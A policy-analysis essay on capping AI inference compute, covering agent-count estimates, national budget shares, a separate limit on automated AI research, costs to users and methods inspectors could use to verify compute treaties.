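Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents upcoming hardware could run. They start with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They count one agent as one continuously running session of a model, such as the models behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

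Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run frontier models at the same time. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Delays in building data centres could mean that all these numbers are reached later.

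Li and Bye note that the quality of agents' work varies, so hours of work are a crude measure of labour. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

Suppose a government nevertheless wanted agents to work no more hours than US knowledge workers do. It could allow only about 24 million agents to run at a time, which is between 14% and 72% of the number Epoch AI expects the hardware to support. Converting that target into FLOP would be difficult. At 7 tokens a second, which Aguirre takes as the pace of human thought, one copy of the example model uses 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If arithmetic were the only limit, the million H100s in the earlier case could run 286 million copies, more than the 171 million frontier-model agents at the top of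 Epoch AI's range for three years of the world's memory production. The real number could be lower, because agents often run faster and carry long histories that fill up the memory, and a frontier model may be larger than the example model. A FLOP budget can therefore restrain the growth of AI labour, but it can't fix the number of agents.

### Who should hold the budget?

Developers are poorly placed to hold the budget because they don't run most of the world's AI, although they know most about how people use their models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Developers also have no control over models they have published. If a bank runs a model that Meta published, counting the compute against Meta's budget would make little sense. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* argues that rules have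 to cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the millions of agents already in circulation.

Cloud providers could hold the budget instead, since they own many of the chips and already bill by the hour. But a developer that rented from three providers could draw on three allowances, unless the providers shared their records. Some developers and governments also run their own data centres, which these budgets would not cover.

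A state's budget could cover everyone within its borders, including its armed forces. The state could divide this budget among data centre operators and count each computation once, against the budget of whoever runs the chips, so that a request passed from a developer to a cloud company isn't counted twice. But the state would be policing itself. Governments might exempt military computing on grounds of secrecy, though rivals would most want that part limited.

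A rule based on location also has to account for foreign customers. A data centre in Malaysia might run an American model for users in India. Counting that compute against Malaysia's budget is easiest, because inspectors can find the building, but Malaysia would then need a far bigger budget than its own people use. Counting it against the budget of the developer's home country would stop American companies from getting around the limit by building abroad.

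### Dividing a total among states

Each country's share depends heavily on the formula. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 were divided equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each could run about 78,000. The United States would have to shut down most of its AI data centres, while many small countries would be allowed far more capacity than they could build.

Sharing by population is easier to defend as fair. The United States has 342 million people, about 4% of the world's population, so it would get roughly 620,000 H100-equivalents. India and China would each get more than four times as many. The US government seems very unlikely to accept this, given that American companies have built much of the existing hardware.

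Shares based on existing capacity would suit the United States and keep China in second place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. National totals may differ less, but the gap between these two sites shows why China would want a different formula. Capacity-based shares would also reward countries for building as fast as possible before the agreement took effect. In the longer term, a country held to a smaller share might leave the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain, and Japan came to resent the ratio and withdrew in the 1930s.

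Tradable permits could make a fair formula easier to accept. Countries could receive permits in proportion to their population, for example, and sell any they didn't need. The United States could then keep most of its data centres running by buying permits from India and others, and the world total would stay the same.

If developers and states could trade compute permits, as governments already trade permits for carbon emissions, it would matter who bought them. The risk from a FLOP depends on its use, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The highest bidders would probably include companies racing to automate AI research and armies trying to get ahead of each other, and trade would move permits to them from hospitals and translation services. A sensible market would therefore need separate permits for the most dangerous uses, or a limit on how many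 any one buyer could hold.

### The nearest precedent

The United States came close to setting national compute budgets in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule set no cap on chip exports to 18 close allies and largely barred exports to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. For most other countries, it capped exports from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance per country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so each cap came to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington.

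The ceilings had large exceptions. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against its country's ceiling. A company that passed a security review could install up to about 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's ordinary ceiling. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. The rule gave allowances to both states and companies, as a deployment budget might have to.

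But it limited installed capacity and let buyers use their chips for any purpose. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. At that rate, they could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty permits, in 14 hours. A ceiling on chips would therefore still need a training cap alongside it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so nobody learned whether the system worked. Smuggling would have been one difficulty. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with smugglers moving about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The rule also depended on American control of chip supply and needed no consent from the countries it limited, whereas a global budget would have to bind the United States as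 well.

Treaty proposals for deployment budgets are much less developed than those for training caps. None of the proposals from MIRI, Aguirre, Miotti, or Larsen and Dean sets a yearly total for deployment compute for a company or a country. Negotiators starting from these texts would still have to decide how large the budget is, what unit it uses, who holds it and what rules govern trading.

### A separate limit on AI research

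A government that worries less about the amount of AI labour in the economy than about AI systems building better AI could limit only the deployment compute that developers use for their own research, without restricting customers' use. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A limit on research would also be easier to explain to the public. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful AI tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

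A total budget is badly suited to this purpose because research agents may need only a small part of it. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. If each handled 10 million tokens a day with the example model, they would use 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, less than 0.2% of the capacity of the million H100s. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of its AI for research. Halving that company's total budget would hurt its customers without forcing any of the research to stop.

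Internal use is also growing much faster than hardware. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That can't continue for long, since a year of monthly doubling would increase use 4,096-fold. But a limit set now would restrain the growth before companies came to depend on it.

The limit should be an absolute amount, not a share of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean's plan to move compute from capability research to customers would reduce research's share, but research compute could still grow if the total grew fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a company's compute grew that fast and it halved research's share over the same year, its research compute would still double.

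The main objection is that nobody can clearly separate internal research from other uses of compute. A developer could move its research team into a separate company that bought access like any other customer. An engineer might use the same agent to fix the billing system in the morning and speed up training code in the afternoon. Defining the limit by purpose, so that it covered AI research wherever it took place, would close the first loophole but make the second problem much harder, because somebody would have to judge what each agent was working on. It would also extend the limit to universities and thousands of small firms.

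Developers also use agents internally to test models and to look for ways of making them safer. A strict limit would slow that work when it might be most useful, but an exemption would give every research team a reason to call its work safety research. A regulator could apply Casper and colleagues' test for training compute, which exempts such work only if it doesn't make the model more capable. Requiring developers to publish the exempt results would also deter them from using the exemption for methods they hoped to keep secret.

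Even a well-enforced limit would reduce the amount of AI research more reliably than it slowed progress, because a few thousand agents could still find one important improvement that human researchers could then apply. The limit would be most effective against research that depends on running huge numbers of agents in parallel, which produces the fastest runaway in Christiano's and AI 2027's accounts. To restrict that research, it would be enough to cover the few developers with frontier models and any company they own or pay to do research, even though the limit would miss some smaller AI research.

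## What would inference limits cost the people who use AI?

A training cap leaves people free to use every existing model. A total budget for deployment compute could restrict that use, because compute used for one task is unavailable for others. If people want more than the budget allows, some of their tasks won't get done, or a weaker model will do them. A government could therefore accept a training cap and still reject a limit on inference.

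### Why users share one cost but not the other

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A trained model is non-rival, but the chips that run it are not. Developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Epoch AI calls this pattern "train once, deploy many".

The example model took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an ordinary reply, however many people use it. Over a billion replies, the training compute works out to 10^15 FLOP per reply, five times the compute for the reply itself. Over 100 billion replies, it falls to 10^13 FLOP per reply, or 5% of the compute for the reply.

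In Epoch AI's formula, the work a model does is proportional to I × T^r, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. If r is 1, a developer that doubles both gets four times the work. Under a training cap, doubling inference compute only doubles the work. If a government also fixes inference compute, developers can increase the work only through better algorithms and software. Users therefore lose more from an inference budget when a training cap is already in force, because running existing models more is one of the few remaining ways to get more out of AI.

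If governments decide which models to allow, as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, limiting inference would restrict models they had already allowed. But they would have based each decision on some assumed level of use. If inspectors tested a model with 10 million tokens per task and found it safe, they would not know whether it was safe with 10 billion. A per-query limit at the tested level would block only untested uses, while an aggregate budget would also cut ordinary requests that nobody considered dangerous.

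### The shortage of 2026

AI companies had to ration their services in the spring of 2026, when demand for agents outgrew the supply of chips. Businesses and programmers were sending OpenAI 15 billion tokens a minute by the end of March, up from 6 billion in October. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was giving up projects for lack of compute, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free up chips.

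The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that Anthropic's service for developers worked 98.95% of the time over 90 days. That is about 23 hours of outages, when the usual standard for cloud companies would allow 13 minutes. Anthropic also told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

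In May, Epoch AI compared the supply of inference with several rough indicators of demand. It estimated that Nvidia's latest chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could generate 6 billion tokens a second when running a large open model on typical coding requests. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With very long requests, the same chips could generate only 500 million, well below the upper figure. Inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and other providers was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI stresses that nobody knows how large the models behind those tokens are, so the two growth rates are not strictly comparable.

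By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. One executive said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% to buy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thought the world had built far too little computing capacity. In early December, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relayed a TechCrunch report that rents were fairly stable overall. Some companies may simply have rented chips that others needed more.

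The easing fits the view Evans put forward in July, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, that the shortage was temporary because demand had jumped mainly in software development while companies were spending a trillion dollars or more on new data centres. In a market, high prices encourage companies to build more capacity, which brings prices down again. A binding legal budget would block this recovery because companies could not use the extra capacity. The shortage would last until the government raised the budget or each task needed less compute.

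### How an aggregate budget would ration use

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 5 trillion ordinary replies from the example model, and its users want 7.5 trillion. The developer could respond in several ways:

| Response | Replies provided | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Cut everyone's allowance equally | 5 trillion | Someone who wanted 30 replies a day gets 20 |
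| Raise the price, if doubling it would halve use | 5 trillion | Each reply costs 1.5 times as much |
| Raise the price, if halving use would take a fourfold increase | 5 trillion | Each reply costs 2.25 times as much |
| Send half the requests to a model with a quarter of the parameters | 7.5 trillion | Half the replies come from a weaker model |

With the smaller model, total compute would be 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so every user could get a reply within the budget. Epoch AI expects a similar shift in a market shortage, with everyday users moving to smaller models while companies keep the largest for valuable work such as coding. The smaller model would be good enough for many requests, so a modest budget might leave few tasks undone.

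Recent evidence on prices points towards the larger increase. According to World Journal, data from two companies that track AI spending suggest that use has not risen in proportion to the fall in token prices. If users respond just as weakly to a price increase, they would pay 50% more in total for a third fewer replies (2.25 × 2/3 = 1.5). The developer would keep the extra money unless the government auctioned the budget or taxed the gain.

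Rationing by price also favours the uses that earn the most money, which may not benefit the public most. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to systems that choose which advertisements and posts users see. A state short of deployment compute might want to cut those systems before medical advice or teaching. But advertising is very profitable, so Meta could outbid hospitals and schools in an open auction.

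### How a per-query limit would hit hard problems

A per-query limit would affect far fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people each send the example model one request. The model handles 1,000 tokens each for 990 of them, 50,000 each for nine, and 10 million for one, a mathematician looking for a proof. A limit of 100,000 tokens per request would affect only the mathematician, whose request accounts for 87% of all the tokens. If the developer also had an aggregate budget, cutting off that request would free enough compute for thousands of ordinary ones.

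Most requests would fit within such a limit. Epoch AI cites data showing that the average request contains about 6,000 tokens and gets a reply of about 800. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, though they can reach several hundred thousand. A limit of 100,000 tokens would interrupt some programmers, while a limit of 1 million would affect very few single requests. A session limit would affect programmers much more, because it counts everything an agent does on a job.

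The losses would be largest on tasks where extra compute helps most. Ord gives the example of a user who spends 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive task. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raise scores much more on advanced mathematics than on medical questions. A limit of 1 million tokens would hardly affect a patient asking a medical question but could prevent a mathematician from getting a proof. Engineers who run long searches for better designs, checking each candidate by simulation, would probably lose out too.

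Heavy use isn't always valuable, though. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord describes how an early version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle. He thinks a person would have done it for under $5. A per-query limit would prevent this waste, but also the proofs and designs. A regulator could let scientists apply for exemptions, but somebody would have to judge each application, and people with dangerous plans could apply too.

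### Who would get less?

Even without a legal limit, richer users get better results from AI. Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that use the most inference compute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless person drink the same Coca-Cola. Chatbots used to be a bit like that, since most people got much the same service, but Ord thinks this is no longer true.

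In a shortage, small customers may also pay more for the same chips. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had been asking customers with small, short contracts for $15 or more an hour per Nvidia Blackwell chip. In November it reportedly cut the price to between $10 and $12. Analysts at New Street Research think this merely brought small customers close to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*. If so, small customers had been paying at least 25% more. If developers rationed an aggregate budget by price, this kind of premium could become permanent.

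Other designs could narrow the gap between rich and poor users. Equal quotas would give a student as much compute as a banker if neither could buy more or open extra accounts. A per-query limit would stop anyone from buying far better answers than everyone else, although rich users could still send more requests.

The effect on each country would depend mainly on how governments divided an aggregate budget. If the chips in Epoch AI's estimate were all answering typical coding requests, equal sharing would give each person on Earth about 2 million written tokens a month. A Meta employee would use up that share in about two days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of usage at the company. Equal sharing would therefore severely cut the compute available to heavy users in rich countries and give most people in poor countries far more than they have now.

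A country with few data centres or unreliable electricity would benefit from its share of inference compute only if it could use that share on chips abroad or sell it. Shares based on existing capacity would preserve today's gap in capacity. A country short of doctors might benefit greatly from AI medical advice, which needs little inference per question. A per-query limit would barely affect that use, but an aggregate budget that doubled the price of every reply could make the advice too expensive for many patients.

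### A training cap has costs too

Under a training cap, users keep their current models but lose the better ones that developers would have built. By Epoch AI's formula, that loss could be larger than the loss from rationing inference. If r is 1.2, a model with 100 times the training compute, roughly one GPT generation, could do about 250 times as much work with the same inference compute, while cutting deployment compute by a third would reduce the work by only a third. The formula holds over a limited range, so the real gain from the larger model could be much smaller. Scher and colleagues expect their halt might last decades, so the people who lost out would include patients waiting for treatments that better models might have helped to find. They wouldn't know what they had missed, whereas users notice rationing as soon as their allowance runs out.

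This is a good answer to anyone who calls training caps harmless to users and inference limits unacceptable. It doesn't justify adding an inference limit to a training cap, because users would then suffer both losses. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of better models because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. A government could accept an inference limit for the same reason, but only if the limit greatly reduced the danger. An aggregate inference budget does little to stop one dangerous task, so it is hard to defend this way unless the danger comes from the total amount of AI labour.

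### Can a limit avoid most of the losses?

A government could restrict only the uses that carry a lot of risk and bring the public little immediate benefit. This works best for a separate limit on automated AI research, where the public would again mainly lose out on better future models. It doesn't help the case for an aggregate budget, which would take compute from translators and teachers as well as AI researchers.

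The same reply works only partly for a per-query limit. A company looking for weaknesses in its own software needs the same kind of long, repeated search as a criminal looking for a way in, and nobody can tell them apart by counting tokens. The company could keep most of the benefit by running its search on its own chips under a special licence, but small firms and volunteers who maintain free software would probably find a licence harder to get.

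Legislators could also set a limit so high that almost nobody reaches it today. This answer is convincing for a per-query limit, since a limit of, say, 10 million tokens would spare nearly all requests and still prevent the very longest attempts. But such a limit gives less protection, because many hacking exercises need fewer than 10 million tokens.

An aggregate budget would have almost no effect on users at first, because it wouldn't reduce anyone's use until total use reached the limit. If governments set the budget at ten times present use and use grew tenfold a year, it would start to limit use after one year. If use grew only as fast as Epoch AI estimates capacity is growing, that would take a little under two years. A training cap would bring the date closer by giving developers a reason to replace training with inference. The budget would mainly be useful for preventing a sudden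 increase in use, for example if AI systems began doing most AI research.

A fixed limit would also restrict users less if each task needed less compute, though falling prices overstate this benefit because they partly reflect cheaper chips. A training cap would block some of the more efficient models, so users would benefit more under an aggregate budget alone than under one combined with a training cap.

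Under a per-query limit, greater efficiency would help the mathematician and the hacker equally. If a proof and an attack each take 10 million tokens today but only 1 million in two years, both would then fit under a limit that blocks them now. If a government lowered the limit to block the attack again, it would also block the proof.

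## Why is deployment compute harder to monitor than training, and what could inspectors measure?

If inspectors can't tell whether companies are obeying a limit on compute, only the honest companies will obey it. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, but anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on far fewer. Even governments that want to cap only training have to monitor deployment, to make sure that chips supposedly running old models aren't training new ones.

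### How the two activities look to an inspector

The table compares a training run right at a cap of 10^24 FLOP with ordinary use of a finished model. The chip counts assume H100s that sustain 40% of their nominal 10^15 FLOP/s.

| | Training run of 10^24 FLOP | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 H100s for a month, or 100 for most of a year | One to a few dozen per copy |
| Connections | Fast links between all the chips | Fast links only between chips that share a copy |
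| Duration | Weeks or months | Seconds for a reply, days for a long agent job |
| Sites and operators | Usually one site and one developer | Data centres, offices and homes, run by anyone with a copy |
| Hardware | Mostly identical high-end chips | Many kinds of chip, including older ones and those in ordinary computers |
| Private information | Mainly the developer's code and data | Also users' messages and files |

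Training needs fast connections because all the chips adjust the same parameters. After each step, often about once a second, they have to combine their corrections. For the example model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Separate copies of a finished model only need to exchange text, at about four bytes per token.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer who rents many chips joined by a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. Cloud companies can already identify such customers from the data they collect for billing. They can't identify inference this way, because a customer running it might rent two chips or 2,000 and connect them in almost any way.

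The hardware used for deployment is also harder to list. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database of more than 180 chips that companies have used to develop or run AI models. A developer planning a big training run will choose from the few best, but someone running a small model can use most of them.

Monitoring inference may intrude on users' privacy more than monitoring training does, because somebody may have to look at what users asked for to find out whether the inference served a dangerous purpose. An inspector can learn that a training run broke the cap without reading anyone's messages. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether the technical data that cloud companies hold could reveal malicious hacking in an inference workload.

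The contrast is sharpest for small clusters. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of nominal speed, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so a 10^24 FLOP training run would take them five years. The two years given earlier assumed full nominal speed. Five years is slow enough for the threshold to make sense for a training cap.

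The same 16 chips can run a finished model as soon as somebody copies it onto them. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the example model takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Even at 10% of nominal speed, they could process 8,000 tokens a second, or about 250 billion a year, enough for 5,000 hacking attempts, each with AISI's largest token budget. Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't restrict such use, so this isn't a flaw in it, but the same threshold would leave a large gap in a treaty that limited inference.

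### What methods do inspectors have?

Inspectors enforcing a cap on training compute would have to count chips and tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, which is harder than counting them. To enforce a limit on inference, they would also have to measure how much inference the chips did and for whom, which is harder still.

| Method | What it measures | Maturity | Main cost |
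|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and inspections | How many chips exist and where | Could start now | Inspectors need access to sensitive sites |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training | Tests on single chips and in simulations | False alarms, and many meters if the hidden run is small |
| Network taps | What data chips exchange | Research stage | New devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest versions |
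| Limits on connections | Nothing, but they hinder training | Basic equipment exists | Slower service for models spread over many chips |
| Rerunning sampled outputs | Whether the declared model produced an output | Research stage | Secure computers and stored copies of users' text |
| Proofs of memory or work | How much capacity is left over for hidden work | Research stage | Some of the chips' time and memory |
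| Metered licences in hardware | Operations performed | Early design | New chips, and somebody with power to switch them off |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines most of these methods for governments that don't trust each other, and groups them into six layers. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use devices attached from outside (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

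The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. Baker and colleagues think people will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of those answers involve equipment nobody has built or tested under attack.

Their study covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They see some benefit in leaving out smaller activity, because doing so keeps governments from intruding on ordinary computing, but they concede that advanced AI might be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. Only the features inside chips and the network taps might reveal small-scale use. Power sensors would miss it because it falls within their margin of error, and it takes so few people that there may be no potential whistleblower.

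### Counting the chips

A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards, and inspectors visit data centres to check it. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine company reports with supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to sites a country hasn't declared). None of this needs new technology, and it resembles what arms inspectors already do.

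Outsiders can already make a rough count of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and uses customs records to trace where the chips go. It finds that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute.

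But The Decoder notes that manufacturers often don't disclose exact sales. If inspectors undercounted January 2026's total of 15 million H100-equivalents by 1%, the missing 150,000 could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in under five hours. A registry kept by the manufacturers should be much more accurate, though it would still miss some smuggled chips and any that a state made in secret.

The count also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With steady growth at that rate, about 60% of all capacity at any moment is less than a year old.

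### Telling training from inference

Counting chips can't show what they are doing. Suppose a developer has a million registered H100s and says that it uses all of them to serve customers. At 30% utilisation, they perform

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year

An illegal run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 0.01% of this compute, the output of 100 chips. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues begin to require approval, would take about one chip in a million. Even a government that put no limit on inference would have to inspect inference sites closely enough to find runs this small. In the draft treaty, monitoring a chip starts with determining whether it is being used for training or inference, and inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until better methods exist.

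This job is called workload classification, and most recent research on it relies on measuring electricity use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power going into a single Nvidia H200 chip 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The moment when training updates the parameters was especially easy to recognise. They also made 680 traces of training disguised as inference, and the method still worked against many of the disguises but not all.

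*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power draw, so it doesn't slow them down. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the accuracy of this approach at 98.2%, falling to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. The approach is weaker in a treaty because the suspected cheat controls the hardware that produces the readings. More detailed measurements inside a chip can slow it down greatly. WAVE, which distinguishes types of inference, makes the chip take at least 13 times as long to do its work.

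Kimpson and colleagues wanted a method that requires no trust in the operator, so they studied a power meter on the cable that supplies a whole site. Chips in a training run draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange corrections. This cycle repeats about once a second, with slight changes in speed. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The researchers' software looks for a slowly drifting rhythm, using a technique that engineers developed to follow faint sounds in sonar.

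The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training when set to raise a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods. It needs only two meter readings a second. Of eight ways of hiding the rhythm, one worked well, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But when the software judged a full day of readings, it still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with false alarms on 0.1% of days. Experiments on small models suggested that this disguise would also force the developer to use about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

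These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data. The software detects a rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. The researchers also didn't model energy storage large enough to even out a site's power draw completely.

The bigger problem for a low cap is that a violation could use a tiny share of a site's power. In the main simulations, one job accounts for 90% of the power that AI work draws at the site, and the researchers tested shares down to 20%. The 100 diverted chips in the earlier case would account for 0.01%. To notice them, inspectors would need a meter on every rack, the cabinet that holds a group of chips. A million chips at 72 to a rack would take about 14,000 meters. If the method worked as well on a rack as on a whole site, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per meter per day would mean about 14 false alarms a day. Inspectors could manage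 that if a quick look at the rack settled each one, but it could be a heavy burden if each one led to a dispute between two governments.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that workload classification works only as long as the two leave different traces. A power meter might show only inference at a site where a model was attempting problems for reinforcement learning or generating data to train another model elsewhere. If a treaty counts that inference as training, inspectors need both meters and records of where the output went.

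### Watching and limiting the network

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so that a secure computer can check whether it matches the work a company has declared. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could attach some types of tap to existing chips. Both sides would have to examine the taps first, because a tap that could read a company's internal traffic might also be used to steal its models.

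Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between racks, so that chips can exchange enough text to serve users but not enough data to train a model together. A one-megabyte-per-second link can carry about 250,000 tokens a second, far more than a few dozen chips would normally generate. Sending one full set of corrections for the example model over this link would take more than two days, so a training run with 100,000 updates would take over 600 years.

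Limiting the connections between groups of chips is cheap and doesn't require anyone to read the traffic, but researchers have already found ways for distant groups to exchange corrections much less often and in compressed form. The limit would therefore slow training by less than simple arithmetic suggests, and it might work only until somebody improved those methods. It would also hinder very large models that run across several racks and services that handle video. It would do little to enforce a limit on inference, since a dangerous request and its answer are only text, which needs little bandwidth.

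### Metering inference

Inspectors can check a company's account of its own inference by rerunning some of it. The company records each request, the reply and the model that produced it. Inspectors choose a random sample, run the same requests through the recorded model on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the replies came from a different model than the one recorded, the formula for repeated attempts gives a sample of 500 a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.01% did, a 99% chance would require a sample of about 46,000. Rerunning that many ordinary replies from the example model would take one H100 only about six hours.

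Deciding what counts as a match is harder. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, so rerunning the same model on the same request can sometimes produce a different word, and the two replies diverge from that point on. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a company might hide cheating within that tolerance. Companies would also have to store users' requests and replies until inspectors had chosen their sample, creating a large collection of private text. To protect that text, the secure computer could report only whether each output matched.

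Rerunning a declared reply shows that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors have to add up the compute that all declared activity should have used and compare it with the total the site could have supplied. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and they would estimate the site's total using power meters and other sensors.

How precisely inspectors must measure compute depends on the rule they are enforcing. If they could account for 95% of the compute at a site with a million H100s, the remaining 5% would be 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for 470 illegal training runs at the cap. A 5% error would hardly matter for an aggregate budget, since a developer could exceed its allowance by at most about 5%. Compute accounting may therefore be good enough to enforce a deployment budget long before it can rule out a single hidden training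 run.

Inspectors could also test a site's spare capacity directly. In a proof of memory, they have the chips fill all unused memory with data that takes time to calculate, then ask for random pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had used the space for something else couldn't return them in time. A proof of work tests spare processing capacity by giving the chips enough extra calculation to keep them fully occupied.

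A proof of memory would detect training more easily than inference. Common training methods store about 16 bytes for each parameter, so training the example model takes 1,600 gigabytes, more than the memory of 16 H100s. An extra copy that only answers questions takes 100 gigabytes, or 8% of those chips' memory. A small model could fit into less than 1%, so inspectors would have to account for almost every gigabyte. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated either kind of proof across an entire data centre.

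### Meters inside the chip

A metered licence would count operations in the hardware. A chip would arrive with permission to perform a certain number of operations and, after using them up, would stop or slow down until it received permission for more. In principle, this would give inspectors a running total without samples or stored text, and would limit use as well as measure it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed design that could prove a chip did not perform certain operations by accounting for everything it did do. The design is part of a wider project that is still at an early stage. The same survey found that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

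A meter built into the chip also has to resist a state that owns the chip and has years to take it apart. Each government would worry that a rival had hidden something in the design, especially if the rival's companies made it. Whoever issues the permissions could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown.

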